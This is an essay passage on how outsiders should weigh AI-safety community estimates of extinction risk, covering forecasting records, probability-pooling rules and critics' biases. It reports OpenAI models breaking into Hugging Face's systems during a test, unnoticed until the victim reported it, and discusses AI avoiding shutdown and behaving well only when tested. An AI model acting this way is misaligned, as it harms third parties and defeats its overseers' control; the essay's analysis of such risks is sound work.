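Nine of the people who spoke to the New York Times said that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff from several laboratories met to discuss what to do. A visible jump in alarm after a real incident counts against Newport's theory that rationalists always sound alarmed. But it was one incident, so even if a thousand people became more worried because of it, their worry would reflect only one new piece of evidence.

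By the same reasoning, each further estimate from the same company adds little. Lin, another Anthropic researcher, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI could "completely remove humanity from the equation", according to Business Today's *Anthropic researcher calls for AI slowdown*. An outsider who already knew Hubinger's figure should barely change their own estimate after learning Lin's.

### Laboratory staff who aren't convinced

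Other insiders think the warnings are overblown. In September 2026 the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian retelling of the BBC report, says that some of them responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They complained that extinction claims rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated for the same reason.

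Coxon partly concedes the complaint. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him as saying that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to work on it. The lack of detail doesn't make his claim less probable. A vague claim is always at least as probable as any detailed version of it, because more things have to happen for the detailed version to be true. But vagueness makes a claim hard to check, so people who accept it are relying more heavily on the person who made it.

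The people named in the BBC report are less dismissive than the laughter suggests. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Hubinger could agree with that, because he puts the risk at a little over 10 per cent and so doesn't think it inevitable. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said people laughed partly because the idea was so old. He has since founded an AI safety research company.

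The BBC's interviews with a handful of people its journalist happened to reach can't show how common scepticism is, just as Palisade's twelve interviews can't show how common fear is. But the BBC's interviews do suggest that people with inside knowledge don't necessarily become alarmed, since some of Coxon's former colleagues saw much the same things he did and weren't frightened.

### Yudkowsky's record

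Outsiders can also check how people's earlier predictions turned out. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) did this for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the person critics most often call the guru. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, takes the danger seriously and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He thought people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky, who had begun to say that doom was practically certain.

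Two of the predictions Garfinkel lists have clearly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that would improve itself until it took over the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter much more. Progress since then has looked more like Hanson's account, though Hanson also praised a project to teach a computer common sense by hand, which failed. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around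 50 per cent when his arguments still had large gaps, and that he had never publicly taken his failed predictions into account.

Garfinkel says he deliberately picked failures. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky was already widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes. Such a list can show that someone has been both very confident and badly wrong, but not how often. Yudkowsky has also had successes. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, and he had given this at least a 16 per cent chance of happening by then, compared with about 8 per cent from Christiano, 8.6 per cent from the tournament's experts and 2.3 per cent from its superforecasters.

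Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole method, arguing that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather and that a mixed track record is "the price of entry". People who avoid bold claims don't accumulate an embarrassing list of errors, so audits like Garfinkel's favor the cautious and the quiet. Ngo would rather people relied on Yudkowsky to decide which ideas deserve attention than how probable those ideas are. He told readers to study Christiano's detailed list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky instead.

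Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker doesn't by itself mean that someone's probabilities deserve extra weight. He agreed that Christiano's list was more useful than his own post, but said that people new to a subject form their views partly from arguments and partly from other people, so they need both. Garfinkel is right about outsiders looking at a p(doom). Ngo advises them to take the danger seriously, but most of them want to know whether the probability is 5 per cent or 99. Even Ngo thought that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

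Ngo also said that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this shift was much better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. That would be true if they had all tested Yudkowsky's arguments and could have rejected them. If many of them were copying him or each other, the shift mostly shows that he is persuasive.

Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. An audit of a person's record can't refute an argument, and Garfinkel didn't claim that his had. But it can make an outsider hesitate over a figure like 99 per cent, which goes well beyond anything they could work out from the arguments.

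### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has made forecasts that are much easier to grade. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that the things it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace continued, 24 months of the scenario's events would take about 37 months.

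The group deserves credit for publishing dated predictions and then saying that events moved more slowly than predicted. But it graded its own predictions, and it's easy to be generous when judging whether a loosely worded prediction is "on track". The predictions that came roughly true were about capabilities and money. Nothing that happened in 2025 could have tested whether the AI in the story would turn against people.

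So *AI 2027* went too fast and the superforecasters went too slow. Anyone who had simply averaged the two would have done rather well.

### Why good forecasts of AI progress aren't enough

The sceptics' poor forecasts of AI progress may give little reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction, because those estimates could rest almost entirely on what they expect powerful AI to do. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI has a 90 per cent chance of becoming extremely powerful by 2100, and that such AI would then have a 0.13 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Their overall estimate is about 0.12 per cent. If they became certain that AI would be extremely powerful by then, their estimate would rise only to 0.13 per cent.

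This calculation is slightly too favourable to the sceptics in the 2023 study. They partly assumed that change would be slow, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. If AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, they should also reconsider the 0.13 per cent. How far they should raise it depends on the second premise, which no one can settle using test scores.

Worried people can also be right about capabilities for reasons that don't support their arguments about extinction. Someone who always expects technology to change everything soon would have made good forecasts about AI in 2022, bad ones about hydrogen that year, and very bad ones about nanotechnology in 1999.

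### How little survival proves so far

Critics sometimes point out that people have been predicting doom for years and humanity has survived. This is a good reply to a confident prediction with a date. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that humanity would be extinct by 2010 gave survival a 1 per cent chance. If the danger was negligible, survival was about 100 times as likely as that.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence against a moderate estimate over a long period. In 2023 the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.3 per cent a year, and humanity would have had a 99 per cent chance of getting through the first three years. The sceptics also expected humanity to get through those years, so the fact that it did barely helps to show which group is right. Even reaching 2050 safely would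 be about 0.92 times as likely on the worried group's estimate as on the sceptics'.

Hubinger's figure is easier to test because he gave a shorter period, but ten years without a catastrophe would still be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an outsider thinks that a 10 per cent risk over the next decade and a 0.1 per cent risk are equally likely to be correct. If everyone is alive in 2036, the outsider should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 per cent to 47.

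It would be slower still if most of the danger came at the end. Yudkowsky expects disaster once somebody builds superintelligence, so he too expects people to survive until then. Coxon wrote only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so survival into the 2030s won't show he was wrong.

### Tests that would come sooner

The 22 participants in the 2023 study spent much of their time looking for events that might happen before 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their estimate of doom if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the method with an imaginary forecaster called Eve, who puts the risk of doom at 3 per cent. She sees a 15 per cent chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people, but her estimate would still be 3 per cent afterwards, so the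 question is useless to her. It would be useful to someone whose estimate would rise from 20 per cent to 32 per cent if the attack happened and fall to 16 per cent if it didn't.

They were thoughtful people who had looked hard for a decisive test. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups by about one point.

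Even a good question needs a clear definition. When the Institute posted its summary on LessWrong, a reader asked what exactly the AI would have to do, because one version of the criteria, which involved breaking into secure private computing clusters and running there in a decentralised way, seemed much harder than the rest. The definition has mattered a lot since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. They got into somebody else's systems, but that alone doesn't show that they could have kept themselves running against human opposition, and people can easily disagree about how close they came to doing so.

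Some questions that will have answers by 2030 are mainly about capabilities. For example, the tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts gave it 9 per cent. If he does, that will favour the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one, but it will be little evidence of what such systems would do to people.

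Outsiders should pay more attention to events that the two camps predict differently because they disagree about the second premise. One example is whether dangerous behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable. If developers can correct AI systems the way engineers correct other faults, break-ins like the one in July should become rarer for a given amount of use, including when the models have no sign that anyone is testing them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, models should behave well in tests but continue to behave in surprising ways elsewhere.

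Sceptics and the worried also disagree about how people will respond to a warning. Sceptics often expect companies and governments to slow down when the danger becomes obvious, while the worried expect competition to stop them from doing so. The New York Times report contains some evidence for each view. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but the companies feared that agreeing to do so would break competition law and worried that Chinese firms would overtake them. If the laboratories still haven't slowed down after two or three more incidents as serious as the Hugging Face incident, the sceptics will have lost one of their better reasons for optimism.

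Both camps could state now how likely they think each of these outcomes is. Otherwise, each camp will probably say that the next incident is what it expected.

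## Deciding how much weight to give the estimates

Most of the events that could settle the dispute are years away, and outsiders need some view in the meantime. An outsider who has found a fair amount of copying, selection and pressure in the AI safety community may want to rely less on its estimates. Alexander and the worried group in the 2023 study both gave roughly 20 per cent, so that can serve as the community's figure. The outsider then has to decide how far below 20 per cent to go.

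Discounting the community's testimony can move outsiders no further than their reference estimate, the probability they would hold if they ignored that testimony. An outsider whose reference estimate is 1 per cent has no reason to go below it, however badly the community does on the checks.

An outsider who ignores the testimony disregards only the fact that members believe in the danger. The outsider still considers the members' arguments, as far as he or she can follow them, and anything he or she can confirm about how AI systems behave.

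### Where a reference estimate can come from

An outsider can get a reference estimate by giving each premise a probability and multiplying them, as in the earlier illustration with 80 and 50 per cent. This works only if the outsider chooses the probabilities themselves, because copying Carlsmith's figures for each step would mean relying on the community's testimony again.

A second starting point is how long our species has already survived. Humans have been around for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the risk of extinction from natural causes is very probably below one in a thousand per century. But for almost all of that time nobody was building powerful AI, so we can learn little from this record about the risk of building it.

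An outsider could instead use an estimate from people with fewer ties to the community. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament said 0.38 per cent, and the median AI researcher in the surveys said 5 or 10 per cent. Both groups had some exposure to the community's arguments, and both have weaknesses of their own.

A fourth option is to use a formal model. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates also argued that averages mislead when someone's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk was more likely than not to be under 3 per cent.

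That 1.6 per cent depends on how the model averages. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 30 per cent. The simple average is about 15 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 2 per cent. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers disputed the use of geometric means, and Bates agreed that there was a reasonable case for simple averages. The simple average is the correct probability for someone who has to make a decision without knowing which of two equally likely values is right.

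So no reference estimate is free of judgement. The 1 per cent in the calculations below is only an illustration.

### From the checks to a weight

The outsider can now combine the community's estimate with the reference estimate. A weight of 1 on the community means deferring to it fully, and a weight of 0 means keeping the reference estimate. The two usual ways of combining them give quite different answers.

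Averaging the probabilities with a weight of 0.5 gives 10.5 per cent, halfway between 20 and 1. Averaging log-odds means converting each probability to odds, taking logarithms, averaging those and converting back. With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 99, and the square root of 4 × 99 is 19.9, so the combined odds are 1 to 19.9, or 4.8 per cent.

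| Weight on the community | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities | Likelihood ratio equivalent to the log-odds result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.6% | 16.2% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 10.5% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 1.9 |

The rule for averaging the estimates can matter as much as the weight given to the community. An outsider who gives the community a weight of 0.5 and averages log-odds reaches 4.8 per cent, as does one who gives it a weight of 0.2 and averages probabilities.

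The last column converts each weight into a likelihood ratio, the measure used in earlier sections. Moving from 1 per cent to 20 per cent multiplies the odds by about 25. Someone who defers fully therefore treats the community's testimony as about 25 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and someone who uses a weight of 0.5 treats it as about five times as likely. An outsider who finds ratios easier to judge than weights can start from this column.

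An outsider can also set the weight from the effective number of opinions, m. If they think their reference estimate is about as accurate as one member's, and that its errors are unrelated to the members' errors, the community's weight should be m/(m + 1). A hundred independent members would get a weight of 0.99. With an error correlation of 0.3 they count as 3.3 people and get 0.77, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as two and get 0.67. So even heavy copying leaves the community with a substantial weight, unless the outsider also has reason to think each member is less accurate than the reference estimate.

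### The case for each averaging rule

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right formula for combining probability estimates depends on what the numbers mean and how their sources are related. Averaging the probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Averaging the log-odds is correct when, for example, both sources are repeating the same evidence.

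The cult accusation in its bluntest form fits the first description. The community's figure of 20 per cent either deserves full trust or is worthless, so its weight is the probability that it deserves trust. Even someone who is 80 per cent sure that the accusation is true should then put the risk at 4.8 per cent (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1), nearly five times the reference estimate of 1 per cent.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, defends the simple average as the better rule of thumb. In its example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert assigns 50 per cent to a different outcome and 25 per cent to each of the other two. Averaging log-odds gives each outcome 32.5 per cent, so the total is 97.5 per cent instead of 100. Averaging probabilities gives each outcome a third, which adds up correctly.

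The author also points out that log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can move the result by any amount. The next table shows this for the outsider, who gives the community's 20 per cent estimate a weight of 0.5, with four different reference estimates.

| Reference estimate | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
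| 0.38% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 10.0% |

An outsider who averages log-odds needs a good reason for using a reference estimate of one in a million, because it makes the result 1/200 of the simple average.

Supporters of log-odds see the same table as an argument for their side. If someone has excellent grounds for saying one in a million, the simple average barely reflects their estimate. One commenter on the post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The simple average makes the ticket look like a bargain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that giving low probabilities more weight may be why log-odds averaging typically beats simple averaging on real forecasts. But those forecasts were about questions that were later answered, so they can't show which rule is better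 for extinction.

Another commenter simulated experts who all watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds did better because it gives those forecasts more influence. The post's author conceded this was a good example.

Log-odds averaging also has the advantage that the outsider gets the same result whether they update each estimate on new evidence and then average, or average first and then update. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this external Bayesianality. Suppose an incident is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. With equal weights, averaging log-odds gives 13.1 per cent in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 22.9 per cent if the outsider updates first and 26 per cent if they average first. The 26 per cent figure is right if the weight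 is the probability that the community can be trusted, because the incident should also raise that probability. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) concludes that each rule succeeds where the other fails.

Most of the defects found so far make the community's testimony somewhat less reliable, and few suggest that it must be either completely reliable or worthless. This favours averaging log-odds for most outsiders, but averaging probabilities is better for those who mainly doubt whether the whole community has gone wrong.

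Both rules assume that the sources don't bring separate evidence. If two people started at 1 per cent and each moved to 20 per cent after finding independent evidence, an outsider who also started at 1 per cent should multiply the two likelihood ratios, which gives 86 per cent. If both had moved because of the same report, the answer would be 20 per cent. This community shares so much of its reading that multiplying would be a serious mistake.

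Tammet and colleagues show that several rules can agree on whether something is more likely than not while giving very different probabilities. People who ask only that question can easily miss the difference. Few people would wait for extinction to become more likely than survival before acting, so an outsider needs the probability itself.

### Applying the same checks to everyone else

Goldman, who gave the guru example discussed earlier, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree. Each applies to the community's critics as much as to its members.

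| Kind of evidence | A question about the community | A question about its critics |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Do members answer the best objections? | Do critics answer the strongest case for danger? |
| Agreement from other experts | How many members reached their view independently? | How many critics did? |
| Appraisals and credentials | Are they experts in forecasting, or only in AI? | Are they experts in AI, or in something else? |
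| Interests and biases | Would a low estimate cost them grants or friends? | Would a high one cost them sales or standing? |
| Track record | Did catastrophe or new technology arrive when they predicted? | Did AI stall when they predicted? |

Novices can learn something from a debate between experts even if they can't follow the arguments. Goldman thinks it is some sign that one expert knows more if she has a rebuttal to every point and the other never does. He warns that a polished debater can give this impression without knowing more. That warning applies both to rationalists, who spend a lot of time arguing, and to executives, who spend a lot on media training.

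He thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge today may later become easy for anyone to check. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Predictions of extinction are an exception, because nobody would be left to check them if they came true.

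Interests are easier to find out, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of reports with drug company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored only the more promising drugs, but it would be unwise to assume that this explains the whole gap.

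Singal was right to discount Jensen Huang's calm about AI risk, because chip and AI company executives have the most obvious interests at stake. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to change course. A warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest is stronger evidence than reassurance that serves it. Critics say, however, that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. If Wang would have given the warning for that reason regardless of the risk, it is weak evidence too.

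Investors who own shares in AI companies similarly benefit if people think the risk is low. Share prices are no better a guide to the likelihood of extinction, because an investor who correctly bets on it won't be alive to collect the money. A high price mainly reflects what people expect to earn if humanity survives.

Academic critics usually have less money at stake, but their reputations and research programmes are at stake too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the existential-risk thesis functions mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and the concentration of computing power, and that a financial bubble has inflated it. Its argument explicitly follows Shoshana Zuboff and Meredith Whittaker, two prominent critics of the technology industry. An outsider who counts each person influenced by Yudkowsky as less than one independent opinion should do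 the same for each person influenced by Zuboff. The claim about distraction also has the weakness that Lewis identified, because a belief can distract people from surveillance and still be true.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts the danger on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. In his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls it a made-up risk that people believe in mainly because of science fiction. If he offers that origin as a reason to think the risk is low, he commits the genetic fallacy. Kaplan has also suggested that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so he can't be dismissing the danger because he thinks AI is weak.

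Professional forecasters have the best general track records and little financial stake in the answer. But their record on AI is poorer, as the 2022 tournament showed, and they tend to use the same method.

Checking only one side for defects such as copied opinions can bias the result more than checking neither. Suppose 100 members of the community say the risk is 20 per cent and 100 critics say it is 1 per cent, but copying has reduced each group to about three independent opinions. An outsider who averages the log-odds gets 4.8 per cent after checking both groups or neither, because the groups get equal weight either way. An outsider who checks only the community weighs three opinions against 100 and gets 1.1 per cent, while one who checks only the critics gets 18.5 per cent. These last two results are biased even though every defect the outsiders found was real.

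### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should disregard all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

The first is induction from similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of other drivers, but nothing resembles extinction by AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is deduction from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, because physicists know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency and can calculate how large an impact would wreck agriculture. No such theory exists for AI. That leaves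 subjective judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Answers in the 2022 forecasting tournament varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less.

They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because scoring can't detect people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

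This is a strong objection to picking the best forecaster and adopting their p(doom), but a weaker argument that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that forecasters report the upper end of their range to be safe, since the penalty for giving almost no chance to something that then happens can be enormous. But under the scoring rules they discuss, forecasters do best on average by reporting the mean of their range. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the risk is 0.1 per cent, and otherwise thinks it is 10 per cent, has a mean of 1.09 per cent. The mean is the right probability to use in a decision, even though it is far above the value they think most likely.

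They also list several reasons why the estimates might be too high, but mention the possibility that the estimates are too low only in a footnote. They defend this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify it, so the burden of proof falls on those with high estimates. That may be a good principle for governments, but an outsider who only wants to know how likely extinction is has no reason to look for errors in only one direction.

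One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay's confident claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk also looks unjustified. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also do some good if it is high.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for unique events can still be useful to policymakers. She disclosed that she was a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. One reason she gave is that forecasts let people see who has been accurate about AI progress. Those track records help in judging the premise that AI will become extremely powerful, but help much less with the premise that it would destroy humanity.

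In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement will reveal whether one is coming.

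The distinction shows that research is especially valuable when it can settle a question before it is too late to act. But the distinction doesn't make the probability smaller. Until the measurements came in, 2 per cent was the right figure for YR4.

They also argue that companies would catch a dangerously single-minded system early, because it would fail at small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. A company would immediately shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly. The Hugging Face attack was a partial test of this argument. It happened during an evaluation, before anyone had put those agents in charge of anything important, which fits the argument. But OpenAI didn't catch the attack itself and found out only because the victim told it.

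Their views have become clearer since then without changing much. Kapoor and contributors to the *AI 2027* scenario agreed in a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), that AI would remain largely a normal tool until a strong form of general intelligence emerged, if it ever did. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out the drawbacks of emergency government powers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises it as arguing that such powers restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden some who aren't responsible for them, and bypass normal government.

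In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them. He expects AI's large effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* still lists the 2024 essay among their foundational work.

### What a discounted estimate can support

The estimates in the first table range from 1.9 to 16.2 per cent, but many decisions would be the same anywhere in that range. With about eight billion people alive, even 1.9 per cent means an expected loss of roughly 150 million lives, so cheap measures that would plausibly reduce the danger are worth taking at either end. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support several measures that would help however AI turns out, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

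Expensive measures are harder to judge, partly because a government also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Suppose a ban on the largest training runs would cut the risk by a tenth. It would save about 15 million lives in expectation if the risk is 1.9 per cent and about 130 million if it is 16.2 per cent. If the ban drove research into countries with weaker safeguards, it could instead cause deaths, whichever figure is right. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting access to powerful AI would do this kind of harm by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. Arguing over whether the community is a cult won't settle whether they are right.

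Some people try to avoid the problem by appealing to the size of the future. If trillions of people might live after us, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost everything else. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the arithmetic behind such claims.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that pessimism about the risk can undermine the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century. On average, it would survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk were only 1 per cent a century, the same change would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain in both cases is one more century of human survival, which is a lot, but far less than trillions of lives.

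The gain becomes astronomical only if the risk falls sharply after this century and stays low. Many longtermists believe it will, for example because a well-designed superintelligence would protect us. Thorstad says this is a strong claim that they need to argue for.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he makes a related objection to the claim, sometimes made by longtermists, that even a minuscule improvement in humanity's chance of a very long future would be worth more than millions of lives. Even a minuscule chance can be hard to get. For humanity to have one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, the risk has to average less than about two in a million per century.

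Thorstad's objections don't lower anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. They matter most to people whose discounted estimate is tiny and who still want it to dominate every decision. Someone whose estimate is 4.8 per cent can justify precautions by the risk to people alive now, without counting trillions of future people.

### Mistakes in applying a discount

The most common mistake is to treat a reason for giving the community's estimates less weight as a refutation of them. Someone has made this mistake if their final estimate is lower than their reference estimate. For example, a person who would have said 1 per cent before hearing of the community, and says 0.1 per cent after reading about its sex parties, has treated an unreliable source as evidence against what it claims.

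An outsider can also easily count one defect twice, because the same fact can go by several names. Suppose they halve the community's weight because its members all read the same books, then halve it again because it is an "echo chamber", when the only evidence for the echo chamber is the books. The second halving cuts the community's weight from 0.5 to 0.25 and, if the outsider averages log-odds, lowers their estimate from 4.8 to 2.2 per cent. Writing down the fact behind each discount usually exposes the repetition. The same problem arises if they lower the community's figure to allow for hidden doubters, and then lower its weight for the same reason.

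People who distrust a group may throw out its evidence along with its opinions. One sign of this is that nothing that happens to AI systems can change their reference estimate. The Hugging Face attack would be evidence even if only effective altruists were worried about it, because the victim reported it independently. If an outsider thinks such an attack is three times as likely in a world where AI is dangerous as in one where it is not, a reference estimate of 1 per cent should rise to about 2.9 per cent. Outsiders should be more cautious about evidence that only the community can vouch for, but they should still judge how likely the reported result is to be wrong separately from how good the researchers' forecasts are.

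The hardest mistake to catch is choosing a weight to fit a preferred answer. Someone who wants to stay under 5 per cent can pick a weight of 0.5 with one averaging rule or 0.2 with the other, and give respectable reasons for either choice. It helps to choose the weight and the rule before doing the calculation. A better test is for outsiders to ask whether they would have trusted the same people more, with the same friends, funders and reading lists, if those people had put the risk at one in a million. If so, they are objecting to the estimate itself.
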